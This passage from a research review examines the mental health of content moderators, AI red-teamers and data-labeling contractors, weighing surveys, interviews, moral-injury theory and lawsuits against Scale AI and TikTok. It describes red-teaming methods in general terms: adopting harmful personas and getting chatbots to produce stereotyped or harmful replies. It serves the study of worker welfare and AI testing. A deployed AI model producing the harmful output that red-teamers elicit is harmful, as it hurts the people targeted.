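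The general population's average score is also uncertain. Abdelkadir and colleagues put it at 9.9, while Spence and DeMarco put it at 4.7. The entertainment company's moderators are about as distressed as the general population if the average is 9.9, but more than twice as distressed if it is 4.7.

The way moderators were recruited probably raised the African scores. The researchers distributed flyers in online groups of moderators, many of them connected to unions that were campaigning over mental health. But non-disclosure agreements and fear of reprisals may have kept some people in bad situations from answering.

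The largest set of diagnoses also comes from this workforce. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD, and attributed it to posts showing murders, suicides, child sexual abuse and terrorism. These diagnoses carry more weight than questionnaire scores, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of PTSD among moderators without knowing how many people the doctors examined and how they chose them. Abdelkadir and colleagues give 140 as the number diagnosed in one place and the number evaluated in another. If both are right, everyone examined was severely ill, which would suggest the group was far from a random sample. Moderators were also suing Meta and its contractors, so a diagnosis could matter to their claims. That is no reason to think they were pretending, but people who feel well have less reason to see a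 psychiatrist or join a lawsuit.

### Counselors and wellness programs

Companies usually answer such findings by pointing to their counselors. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators, all of whom thought the counseling programs did not help. Their main complaint was that what they told counselors reached their managers. Zeyneb, who had moderated for TikTok, said people suffered for it and became more guarded with one another. Others doubted the counselors' skill. One moderator was still in pain from what she had seen when a counselor asked about her plans for the future. Another time, a therapist had her go over an image in such detail that she began to imagine it again.

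There were also too few counselors. Tanisha, a current TikTok moderator, calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 worked on her shift. Another moderator said that group activities were sometimes held on weekends, and that the company threatened to deduct the cost from the pay of anyone who didn't attend. After Pauline went home to South Africa, the only help offered to her was a Kenyan phone number that she couldn't afford to call.

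The survey findings on these services are slightly more favorable. *Content moderator coping strategies*, a further paper based on the online survey by Spence and colleagues, reports lower distress among moderators whose employers offered well-being services. Using the services made no difference to distress, secondary trauma or well-being. Moderators who felt able to talk to their manager were also less distressed, whether or not they did so. Knowing that support exists may help, or companies that offer it may be better places to work in other ways.

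At the entertainment company, where the service was designed for moderators, users had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Sixty-one percent of the moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 percent thought it had improved their mental health. An effective service can look useless in a survey like this because people in a bad state are the most likely to make an appointment. To test whether a new service works, a company would have to offer it to some moderators earlier than to others and compare the two groups.

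The interviews and surveys clearly agree only on confidentiality. In both the online survey and the one at the entertainment company, moderators who worried about confidentiality had more distress and more secondary trauma. Abdelkadir's interviewees asked for therapists from outside the company, and for access to them for six to twelve months after leaving. Using outside therapists would be cheap compared with most reforms, and there are few arguments against it.

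### Exposure or working conditions

Researchers disagree about whether moderators become ill because of how much disturbing material they see or because of quotas, low pay and bad managers. Companies should show each person less of this material if the amount is the cause, but halving it could still leave moderators unwell if the cause is their working conditions.

Spence and her coauthors have the clearest evidence linking more frequent exposure to greater distress. At the entertainment company, moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The daily group also had more secondary trauma. The groups with less than daily exposure hardly differed from each other, so this looks more like a threshold than a steady increase. In the online survey,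 moderators exposed daily also reported more distress than those exposed less than once a month.

Abdelkadir and colleagues' survey shows a dose effect of about the same size, although they argue for looking beyond exposure. Distress rose by 0.9 points for each step on a seven-level scale of frequency, or 5.4 points from bottom to top. The African moderators' distress scores averaged 11 points higher than those of moderators at the entertainment company. Exposure explains perhaps half of that gap, unless seeing such material many times a day is much worse than seeing it once.

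The evidence that working conditions also contribute to distress comes from the interviews. Recruiters had advertised some of the jobs as translation or customer service, and several people learned what the work was only after moving to another country for it. Their work permits then expired while the firms delayed the paperwork. One man said he was frightened whenever he saw a police officer, and another said a Nigerian colleague had killed herself after being unable to go home. Bogale had to meet a target for time spent active in the system, so he kept refreshing an empty queue when he ran out of videos. Such conditions plausibly make people miserable, but the survey had no questions that would show how much permits, pay or targets added to anyone's score.

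Spence and colleagues tried to separate the effects of exposure and the workplace in their online survey. Before they accounted for the workplace, moderators exposed daily scored 3.4 points higher on distress than those exposed less than monthly. They then controlled for whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing material, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The difference fell to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. These three workplace factors accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in distress, while exposure accounted for less than 3 percent.

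Spence and colleagues conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback reduce the effect of exposure. Their results are compatible with this but do not establish it, because the published analysis does not test whether exposure does less harm to people who have such support. Daily exposure may instead be more common in workplaces that are bad in other ways. Or it may make people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks, in which case the three answers are partly results of exposure. Spence and colleagues mention that feeling bad about breaks could itself be a symptom of distress.

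Moderators who heard how their work helped users scored about three points lower. The Nairobi labelers received no such feedback while they were reading.

Gauthier and colleagues favor working conditions and coping as explanations for moderators' symptoms. Hours per day spent on distressing material did not significantly predict PTSD or depression in either of their samples. The best predictor was negative automatic thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", followed by general stress and avoidant coping, which includes drinking and giving up. Moderators who thought their company cared little about wellness were more depressed but did not have significantly more PTSD symptoms.

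Gauthier and colleagues give one reason to doubt that greater exposure to distressing material is harmless. Most of their moderators spent around four hours or less a day on such material, probably because employers capped it, and an effect of exposure is hard to see if everyone gets about the same amount. Caps may not be the whole explanation, since the Seattle moderators averaged 4.7 hours and varied quite a lot.

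The margin of error is also wide. Among the moderators abroad, each extra hour was associated with 0.27 more points on the depression scale, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of 0.65. At the upper end, someone who spends eight hours a day on such material would score nearly four points higher than someone who spends two, enough to put many people over the cut-off of 10. Some African moderators work eight to ten hours a day.

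Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effect of hours while holding constant how many intrusions people had and how much the worst one upset them. If long hours cause worse intrusions, and these make people ill, holding them constant removes part of the effect of hours from the estimate.

Their evidence on the other side also has weaknesses. Thinking "I'm a loser" is close to being a symptom of depression, so we would expect people who think it to be depressed. It also predicted depression three months later, but the researchers did not control for initial depression, which often lasts that long. Workplace culture predicted neither depression nor PTSD at three months, although the researchers imply in their discussion that it did. They measured culture with 13 statements about wellness, such as whether the company provides a coach or a therapist. The statements don't cover the quotas,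 pay or job security that moderators complain about in interviews.

Together, the surveys make a moderate effect of daily exposure fairly likely, about three to five points on the CORE-10. Working conditions may well matter more, but most of the evidence for this comes from distressed people's accounts of their workplace. Exposure and working conditions are also hard to separate, because the employer decides how many hours a moderator spends on the worst material and whether she can skip a video. The best test would be to follow moderators while a company changes only its cap on exposure, and Gauthier and colleagues call for studies of this sort.

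### Moral distress in these studies

None of these questionnaires measures moral distress. A PTSD questionnaire can measure guilt or shame, but it combines them with nightmares and poor sleep in a single score. The secondary trauma scale that Spence and her coauthors developed covers distrust of other people and sadness, but has no questions about what moderators had to do or allow.

One feature of the job does raise a moral problem. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) defines it as repeatedly classifying harmful material without being able to intervene in the situation that produced it. Moderators can remove a video of child abuse, and their reports sometimes lead the police to the abuser, but they can't reach the child while watching. Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 people who did this work. Most tried not to think of the children as real,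 but one did the opposite and felt responsible for making sure that a boy "wasn't on his own going through this trauma", even years after it had happened.

This is closer to moral injury, as Litz and colleagues define it, than to moral distress, because distance and time, not a rule, kept the moderator from helping. Spence and colleagues mention that moderators might suffer moral injury but did not assess it. They also cite earlier research in which volunteer moderators felt guilty about enforcing rules they didn't necessarily agree with. That is very close to Jameton's idea, though volunteers can quit more easily than someone whose work permit depends on the job.

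Like Okinyi, the African moderators complain about how companies treated them. Badru took his concerns directly to the client's representatives, and nothing changed. In the published quotations, nobody describes having to leave up a post they thought dangerous or remove one they thought important. The clearest sign of moral distress concerns some of the firms' own therapists, whom the researchers did not interview. These therapists passed on recommendations for better conditions, which management ignored, and one moderator said they were careful about what they said for fear of getting into trouble themselves.

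Researchers could start measuring moral distress in moderators with just two survey questions, one about how often in the past month they had applied a rule they thought was wrong, and another about how much it had troubled them.

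## Red-teamers who act out harmful users

Red-teamers write the harmful user's side of the conversation themselves, whereas content moderators judge what other people have posted. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a red-teamer takes on the persona of someone like a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist and invents a plan that this person might follow. The red-teamer then judges how harmful the system's output is, documents what happened and starts again. Some personas are vulnerable people, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

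Red-teamers who have to write as racists may first have to learn how racists write. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, studied people who moderate, label or test content, and one red-teamer told them of having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to absorb the language. Gillespie and colleagues quote a motto that a red-teamer suggested in a 2024 Boston Globe article: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Red-teamers succeed only when the system does something bad, so doing the job well means reading abuse that exists because they asked for it.

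Red-teaming generative AI is a new occupation. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience, so it is too early to know how ten years of this work affects a person. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, wrote that few researchers, if any, had studied red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hide how companies do it.

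### Taking part and watching

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming can harm people in a way that moderation does not, because red-teamers help produce the material. They have no new data on red-teamers and argue from other kinds of work. They reason that people who commit violence suffer more than people who only see it, because what they did changes how they see themselves, and that acting cruelly toward someone who isn't real is stressful too. A red-teamer who spends weeks writing as an abuser may therefore feel guilt and shame that a moderator who reads the same text would not.

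They explain the guilt and shame with the moral injury model of Litz and colleagues and an older theory by the psychologist E. Tory Higgins. In Higgins's theory, distress comes from a gap between the person one seems to be and the person one wants to be or ought to be. A red-teamer who thinks of herself as kind, and then finds that she is good at writing cruel messages, has such a gap.

The strongest support comes from studies of American veterans. Several found more PTSD symptoms in those who had killed, even after adjusting for demographic differences and exposure to violence. This adjustment helps separate the effect of taking part from that of exposure, but veterans who killed may have been in worse situations than their combat exposure scores suggest. The studies make it plausible that taking part in violence adds to the distress of being exposed to it, but they don't show how much participation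 adds when nobody gets hurt.

Like red-teaming, slaughterhouse work is a legal, paid and repetitive civilian job. Pendse and colleagues cite research that found PTSD symptoms, intrusions, and higher rates of depression and anxiety among slaughterhouse workers, and they link the symptoms to the workers' active part in killing. However, someone who kills cattle also sees and hears the killing all day. To separate the effects of killing from those of witnessing it, researchers would need to compare workers who kill with others who work near them but don't.

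Both groups harm living creatures. To show that imaginary victims can matter too, Pendse and colleagues turn to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In 1963, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment in virtual reality, with a computer-generated woman as the learner. The participants knew she wasn't real, yet they showed physical and behavioral signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only by text showed weaker signs.

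This is the closest of the analogies, but it still falls well short. Much red-teaming happens in text, and the text version of the experiment produced the weaker response. The participants' stress also occurred during the experiment, which is different from guilt that lasts for months, and people's hearts race during horror films too. Finally, the participants were hurting the character in front of them, while a red-teamer usually isn't trying to hurt the chatbot. The red-teamer's imagined victims are the people a real abuser would target with the chatbot's help.

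Another worry is that a role might stay with red-teamers after they stop playing it, as has happened to some actors. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees and then began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Others had nightmares about things that had happened only to their characters, or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. These are individual cases, so they can't show how often this happens. Actors also use their voices and bodies and may play one part for months, whereas red-teamers type and may change personas several times in an afternoon. The cases support the idea that a role can blur someone's sense of self, which Gillespie and colleagues also fear by comparison with undercover police. They give little support to the idea that acting a role causes moral injury, because an actor who picks up a patient's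 sadness has done nothing to feel guilty about.

People can also change in this way without acting anything out. Pendse and colleagues mention content moderators who adopted fringe views after seeing them repeatedly.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask one group to write attacks and another only to read the resulting conversations, and then compare the two groups over several weeks. None of the studies of red-teamers below did this.

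### What red-teamers told Zhang and colleagues

*AURA* is the main source of firsthand evidence. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues, four of the five from Microsoft Research, surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work.

Zhang and colleagues' most striking finding is that the better someone was at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse that person could feel about having done it. In most jobs, being good at the work helps people's self-respect. The finding fits Higgins's theory and the motto about a sinister imagination. But the researchers based it on what people told them and measured neither skill nor self-image. They also don't say how many red-teamers felt this way, and it may have been one or two.

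The study reports moral injury, poor sleep, intrusions and hypervigilance among content workers too. Its evidence for moral injury comes from people's descriptions, not a questionnaire. Many of these descriptions can't be tied to red-teaming because the respondent's job isn't given. For example, the person who described the work as "scarring" the brain for money may have been a moderator. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare across all 67 people, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale.

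Red-teamers dealt with harmful material for a median of 15 hours a week, while 61 percent of the whole sample did so for 30 to 40 hours. Some seemed fine. One found walks or a game of Tetris enough after occasional sessions, but would make such breaks mandatory for anyone doing the work more than six hours a day. Another did not feel affected enough to use the support services. Five of the nine red-teamers in the survey had used professional support such as therapy, compared with 72 percent of the whole sample.

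Low use of well-being sessions doesn't always mean that people don't need help. One interviewee said that the sessions were "not for vendors". Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about public red-teaming events, which organizers have called safe because nobody used the on-call therapists.

The best evidence for Pendse and colleagues' argument is a remark in *AURA* by a red-teamer who worked from a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring to be able to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". The model's replies could be just as ugly with the list, so if the list made the work easier to bear, writing the prompts must have been part of what hurt. This is one person's remark, but it compares taking part with watching in red-teaming itself, which none of the analogies does.

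Zhang and colleagues later held workshops in which 14 content workers voted on whether 11 challenges from the first phase were accurate. Moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. Only one of the 14 identified as an AI tester, so the vote is weak evidence about red-teamers.

Later papers make this evidence look larger than it is. Gillespie and colleagues say their essay does not come from a particular empirical study, and they cite *AURA* for moral injury. Pendse and colleagues cite *AURA*, the essay and the Boston Globe article, whose authors wrote from experience that the work takes "a deep emotional toll". Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three papers. Shared authorship is normal in a small field, but the claim that red-teaming causes moral injury rests mostly on a handful of interviews and survey answers and one newspaper article.

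None of these papers measures moral distress in Jameton's sense, and a red-teamer who agrees with the purpose of a test may never feel it. He might feel it if he wanted to refuse a task but couldn't, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be in a position to say no. He might also feel it if he found a dangerous flaw and the company released the product anyway. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find get fixed, and Ren and colleagues found that resistance and inertia inside organizations make red-teaming less effective. A non-disclosure agreement may also stop him from warning anyone outside the company.

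### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The main evidence that red-teaming can be harmless comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to "make the AI behave badly". The workers wrote nearly 39,000 attacks, and about 50 people wrote about 80 percent of them. Of the 115 who filled in a demographic survey, 52 percent were women, 82 percent were white, and none was under 25. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour.

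Ganguli and colleagues write that, according to surveys and informal feedback, these workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, but they give no figures for this. Their published ratings come from a second group, reviewers who read finished attacks and judged how well they worked. Pendse and colleagues treat the ratings as evidence about red-teamers, but the reviewers' job was much closer to moderation.

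The reviewers rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Among the more positive feelings, attentive averaged 1.73, active 1.33, alert 1.02, determined 0.98 and inspired 0.92. Upset averaged 0.31, while ashamed, nervous and afraid averaged 0.24 each, and hostile 0.16. One reviewer wrote that the tasks were "so fun".

These scores are reassuring, but they cover 49 responses from a pool of only 15 people. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it through the same chat channel they used to run the work, so unhappy reviewers may have kept quiet or left. The average of 0.24 for "ashamed" could also hide some bad reactions, since three responses of "very" and 46 of "not at all" would produce the same average. Nobody measured the reviewers' feelings before they started or after they stopped.

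Ganguli and colleagues thought reading harmful conversations might be riskier than writing them, the opposite of what Pendse and colleagues argue. They restricted reviewing to a small group of people they knew better, because reviewers would see harmful conversations they had played no part in. The writers chose their own topics and could avoid anything that upset them. In the sample that reviewers tagged by topic, attacks about child abuse and self-harm were less common than attacks about discrimination or violence.

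Choice of topic may explain much of why Anthropic's crowdworkers were more cheerful than the people in *AURA*. A professional whose job is child safety can't avoid the topic of child abuse. Some crowdworkers also produced attacks by filling in the same sentence with different words, which pays well when workers are paid per set and requires little acting. Anthropic's study shows that many people can tolerate short, voluntary red-teaming on topics they choose, but it is a poor guide to full-time work on assigned topics.

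### Twenty Koreans and a stereotype about themselves

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured people's state before and after red-teaming, which neither *AURA* nor the Anthropic study did. The participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and often assume their graduates are less able than people who studied in Seoul. The participants tried to get a chatbot to express this prejudice.

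The researchers advertised on two online forums and warned applicants that they might see offensive content about their education. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, seven showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, on a trauma questionnaire. The researchers excluded them and told them where to find counseling. They also asked applicants about past distress over the stereotype, to make sure participants had experienced it. The 20 people they selected were 19 to 38 years old, and 14 were women. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

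After a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, participants filled in the questionnaires and attacked a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, for 45 minutes. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They then filled in the questionnaires again, before an optional breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing.

| Measure | Change after red-teaming | Effect size (d) | p-value |
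|---|---|---|---|
| Current distress, rated 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma against one's group | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | | 0.708 |

The effect size here is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person, so it reflects how consistently people changed rather than how many points they moved. If the changes followed a bell curve, a value of 1.08 would mean about 86 percent of people became more distressed.

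The rise in distress and negative emotions is therefore unlikely to be chance. The evidence for a fall in collective self-esteem is weaker, because Kim and colleagues ran about ten comparisons, and one result that only just reaches significance could easily occur by chance. Personal self-esteem also fell slightly, and a study of 20 people can easily miss a modest drop. Kim and colleagues nonetheless emphasize that it held steady, and suggest that participants protected it by seeing their pain as a contribution to others.

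Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future. Nobody reported lasting distress to the team afterward, but the team did not give participants a later questionnaire, so it is unclear how soon they recovered.

In interviews, many participants described mixed feelings about success. One was hurt by the replies but proud of a complete attack, and another was angry at having succeeded "too well". This resembles what Zhang and colleagues heard about skill and self-image. A man who failed at every attempt still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call people like him inferior. Another participant was relieved when an attack failed, because the chatbot's refusal seemed to take her side.

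Kim and colleagues report that self-esteem fell more in people who said they had tried harder (a correlation of −0.58), and that negative emotions rose more in people who were more frustrated (0.54). Both results suggest strain more than shame at being good at the task. If such shame were the cause, the people with the most successful attacks should have felt worst. Kim and colleagues had the data to check this but don't report the comparison.

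The study also can't separate the effects of writing the prompts from those of reading the replies. One participant felt guilty about writing prompts that conflicted with her values and about inventing experiences of discrimination. Others suffered mainly from the replies, which they took as evidence of what people privately think. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. A chatbot told to play a snob is poor evidence of what most people believe, but participants seem to have found this hard to remember when the snobbery was realistic and about them. A comparison group that only read the replies would have shown how much distress the insults caused on their own.

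Despite all this, most participants were positive about the experience and willing to do it again, and 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short. They were glad to talk openly about a prejudice they rarely discussed, and thought they could spot forms of it that outsiders would miss. Some who had previously just used AI came to see themselves as people who could protect others from it. One said that the wounds had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical.

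Kim and colleagues call this empowerment. There is no reason to doubt that participants felt it, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence for distress. It comes only from interviews that the research team conducted after a lesson presenting red-teaming as a way to make AI safer. The questionnaires showed no rise in positive emotions. The participants were also volunteers, and the researchers had excluded the applicants who seemed most at risk. Employees assigned to test for prejudice against their own group may feel more distress and less enthusiasm. One red-teamer in *AURA* wanted diverse teams but worried about the long-term effect on people who repeatedly see offensive material about themselves.

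The interviews suggest that distress may affect a test's results. Participants used their own discomfort to decide where to push next, so their feelings influenced which failures they found. When they rated the replies, many tried to set those feelings aside. Some forced themselves to mark a reply as safe because it used statistics, even though it hurt them. If they overcorrected, the developers' records would understate the harm, but nobody compared their ratings with anyone else's.

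### Remedies from other professions

Pendse and colleagues looked for remedies in professions that share part of the red-teamer's job. They take the practice of de-roling from actors, who deliberately leave a role after a performance by doing something that reminds them who they are apart from the character. Some actors imagine the character as a friend from whom they borrowed a few traits. Pendse and colleagues concede that few people want to befriend a malicious user, so they suggest that red-teamers imagine the user as a separate person working alongside them.

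Actors also debrief in groups about how it felt to play their parts. Red-teamers could do the same and learn that their colleagues feel guilty too, which might stop them from concluding that something is wrong with them. Theater teachers recommend doing all this in a separate room. Since many red-teamers work remotely, Pendse and colleagues propose a separate computer profile, username or chat application for the attacks. They also borrow an idea from social work, which is to vary assignments so that nobody always handles the same kind of case. They mention techniques from journalists who handle traumatic images, such as imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen.

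These remedies are largely untested on red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues call their strategies successful in the professions they come from, but describe no trials of de-roling, group debriefing, varied assignments or separate accounts in those professions. Kim and colleagues offered every participant a debriefing and a breathing exercise, but only after the last questionnaire, so the study couldn't show whether either helped.

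Group debriefing has the most evidence behind it. One red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study valued group therapy because the others had been through the same things, and in Spence and colleagues' survey of moderators, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress. But a group can also expose its members to each other's material. One content worker in *AURA* compared the effect of confiding in family to "second-hand smoke". Non-disclosure agreements are another obstacle. Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not cover feelings, and suggest groups that include people from several companies. But it is hard for red-teamers to explain why they feel guilty without saying what they wrote, and a contractor would be wise to ask a lawyer first.

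De-roling makes most sense for someone who can't shake off a persona, and it probably does little for someone who is haunted by an image. Varied assignments would help a person who is always assigned child abuse material, but they would expose colleagues who had previously been spared it. None of these measures helps a red-teamer whose company ignores his findings. Pendse and colleagues also propose that companies tell red-teamers which safety features came out of their work, which might help him if any did. Separate accounts cost almost nothing, so they would be easy to try first. A company could give them to half of a team for a month and compare the two halves.

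Kim and colleagues make two suggestions, which they haven't tested. One is to teach participants beforehand how chatbots come to produce biased replies, so that participants don't mistake those replies for society's views. The other is to count good replies as achievements too, so that a red-teamer whose attacks fail has still found something worth reporting.

The prepared list of prompts is the only remedy here that a red-teamer said relieved the discomfort of having written an attack. Automated red-teaming goes further by having a model write the attacks. Both lose ideas that red-teamers would draw from their own lives. One of the Korean participants, a private tutor, invented a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate for a tutoring job and then phones a friend to sneer at the applicant. He got the idea from older colleagues who had told him why such jobs were hard to find, and probably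 no one would have put it on a list.

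## Contractors in the United States and the Scale AI lawsuit

Some people in the United States who write disturbing prompts for chatbots work at home as independent contractors. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers, recruits such contractors through a platform called Outlier. On January 17, 2025, a group of them filed a class action, Schuster v. Scale AI, in the federal court for Northern California. They say the work made them ill and list moral injury among the harms.

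### The allegations and Scale's answer

The plaintiffs, known as taskers, sued Scale and two related companies, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI. According to Workforce Bulletin, a blog for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, the taskers allege that they had to enter and then monitor material about suicidal thoughts, predation, child sexual assault and other violence. Some say they had to hold traumatic conversations with an AI system for hours, concentrating fully through its repeated follow-up questions. If so, they were both reading such material and helping to produce it, much as red-teamers do.

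The plaintiffs also say the companies didn't accurately disclose how disturbing the work was, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). The Nairobi labelers made a similar complaint about their contracts in their petition to parliament.

The plaintiffs allege injuries including PTSD, depression and anxiety. According to Workforce Bulletin, the complaint uses "moral injury" to mean the problems that can follow when people act against deeply held values, which is only part of Litz and colleagues' definition. The plaintiffs separately allege "institutional betrayal", meaning an employer's failure to prevent highly distressing conditions or respond to them properly. This is close to Shay's version of moral injury.

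Scale rejected the claims. A spokesperson said in January 2025 that contributors get advance notice of sensitive content, can opt out at any time and have access to wellness programs, and that Scale does not take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material. That term usually refers to images and videos, so the last point may not address a complaint about written scenarios. In May 2025, after another lawsuit, Scale told Gazetteer SF that contributors' feedback was "overwhelmingly positive" and that it would keep fighting inaccurate claims (*Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*).

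The case's current status is unclear. An article by the law firm King & Siegel on Scale's later wage settlement mentions the case, but neither it nor the other accounts report a ruling, dismissal or settlement. Without a ruling, the plaintiffs' claims about their work and health remain allegations.

### The wage settlement

Scale's $12.5 million settlement is from a different case, McKinney v. Scale AI, which former contributor Steve McKinney filed in a California state court in December 2024. He argued that Scale had wrongly classified its contributors as independent contractors. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, he alleged that the company periodically took screenshots of contributors' computers, cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice.

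In California, a company that calls a worker a contractor must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. If the company fails to prove even one of these, the worker is an employee, with a right to the minimum wage, overtime and reimbursement for work expenses. The second test is hard for Scale to meet because it sells labeled data.

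Scale settled without admitting liability, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. They don't need to show injury to be covered, so the settlement is not evidence that the work made anyone ill.

The two cases are easy to confuse because the same lawyers brought both. When Clarkson Law Firm announced the wage suit, it also accused Scale of forcing workers to view "gruesome content". Other suppliers of AI trainers have since faced similar wage suits. Clarkson sued Surge AI in May 2025, according to the firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports a suit against a startup that supplies workers for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

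### Contractor status

An employee who becomes ill from work can usually claim workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays without proof that the employer was careless. In return, the employee generally can't sue the employer for negligence. California sets a high bar for psychiatric claims, normally requiring a diagnosis and proof that work was the main cause. Contractors have no such insurance. They can sue for negligence, as the Schuster plaintiffs did, but must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

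This puts the two Scale cases in some tension. In the wage case, the plaintiffs argued that contributors were employees. If a court agreed, Scale could argue that workers' compensation was the Schuster plaintiffs' only remedy. That defense might fail, because California lets employees sue an employer that carried no compensation insurance for them, and a company that treats people as contractors may well have bought none. The settlement did not resolve whether contributors were employees.

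A lawsuit by two TikTok moderators, Reece Young and Ashley Velez, shows how a court may treat a technology company that doesn't formally employ the worker. They worked for outsourcing firms but sued ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in 2022. They said they had watched hours of video showing violence against children, bestiality and necrophilia under strict productivity standards. They also said they had to choose among 100 tags for marking violations, up from 20, according to Michigan Public (2022).

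In California, a company is ordinarily not liable for injuries to its contractors' employees. But Judge Vince Chhabria let the negligence claim proceed because the moderators had plausibly alleged that TikTok controlled much of their work, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances TikTok moderators' suit over harm from disturbing content*. They had to use its software, which they said kept them from escaping graphic videos. He noted that the company could have blurred images, muted the sound, sorted videos more accurately or limited viewing to four hours in a row. He also rejected ByteDance's argument that such claims require a physical injury.

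Another judge wouldn't have to follow this decision, and at that stage Chhabria had to assume that the moderators' allegations were true. But the decision helps the Schuster plaintiffs, who dealt with Scale's own platform rather than an outsourcing firm. Evidence of screenshots and time limits, if it exists, would support both a wage claim and a claim that Scale controlled the conditions that hurt them.

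The Schuster plaintiffs sued for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law. Chhabria dismissed the TikTok moderators' claim under that law because they had worked outside California. Any Outlier contractor who worked from another state could have the same problem.

### Arbitration

Many work contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. Hearings are usually closed, and other workers often can't learn the result or rely on it in their own cases. If the contract also bars class actions, each worker has to bring a separate claim, which may cost more than the worker could recover.

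Velez had signed an arbitration agreement with her employer, the outsourcing company Telus, but not with TikTok. Although she sued only TikTok, Chhabria sent her claims to arbitration. According to Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*, he reasoned that her employment with Telus was central to her case and that she couldn't avoid the agreement by leaving Telus out of the lawsuit. He also thought TikTok could hardly have imposed the alleged policies without influencing Telus. The control that made TikTok a plausible defendant also helped tie Velez's claims to her Telus contract. Young's claims stayed in court.

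The Schuster plaintiffs may face a similar dispute. Scale's general terms of service waive class actions, according to ConductAtlas' *Class Action Waiver*, but Outlier contractors may have accepted different terms. If the contractors agreed to arbitrate, the public may never learn what they had to write or how Scale answered their requests for help.

### Proving that the work caused the illness

In a California negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the company's carelessness was a substantial factor in the injury. It doesn't have to be the only cause, and a company can't escape liability just because the worker was unusually vulnerable. Even so, a contractor who became depressed while working on Outlier may have been depressed before or short of money.

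The research on moderators would help both sides. Scale's lawyers could cite Gauthier and colleagues, who found no significant effect of hours, and the plaintiffs could cite Spence and DeMarco, who linked daily exposure to distress. Neither team studied people who write disturbing scenarios for a chatbot, so an expert witness would have to extrapolate from moderators.

Individual records would be more useful, and could prevent disputes over daily workload like the one at Sama. A platform that logs each task could show what a contractor wrote, how long she worked, and whether she had asked to stop. Medical records from before she started would help show what changed. For a class action, though, the plaintiffs must also persuade a judge that their cases have enough in common, and while they may all have received the same poor warning, each has a separate medical history.

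Another reason PTSD could be hard to establish is that an invented scenario may not meet the exposure criterion, even if writing it caused nightmares. Moral injury has no such criterion, but it also has no agreed cut-off that a court could use. The plaintiffs may not need the label, because California courts can award damages for serious emotional distress, which could include guilt over what someone had to write.

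### The Facebook settlement of 2020

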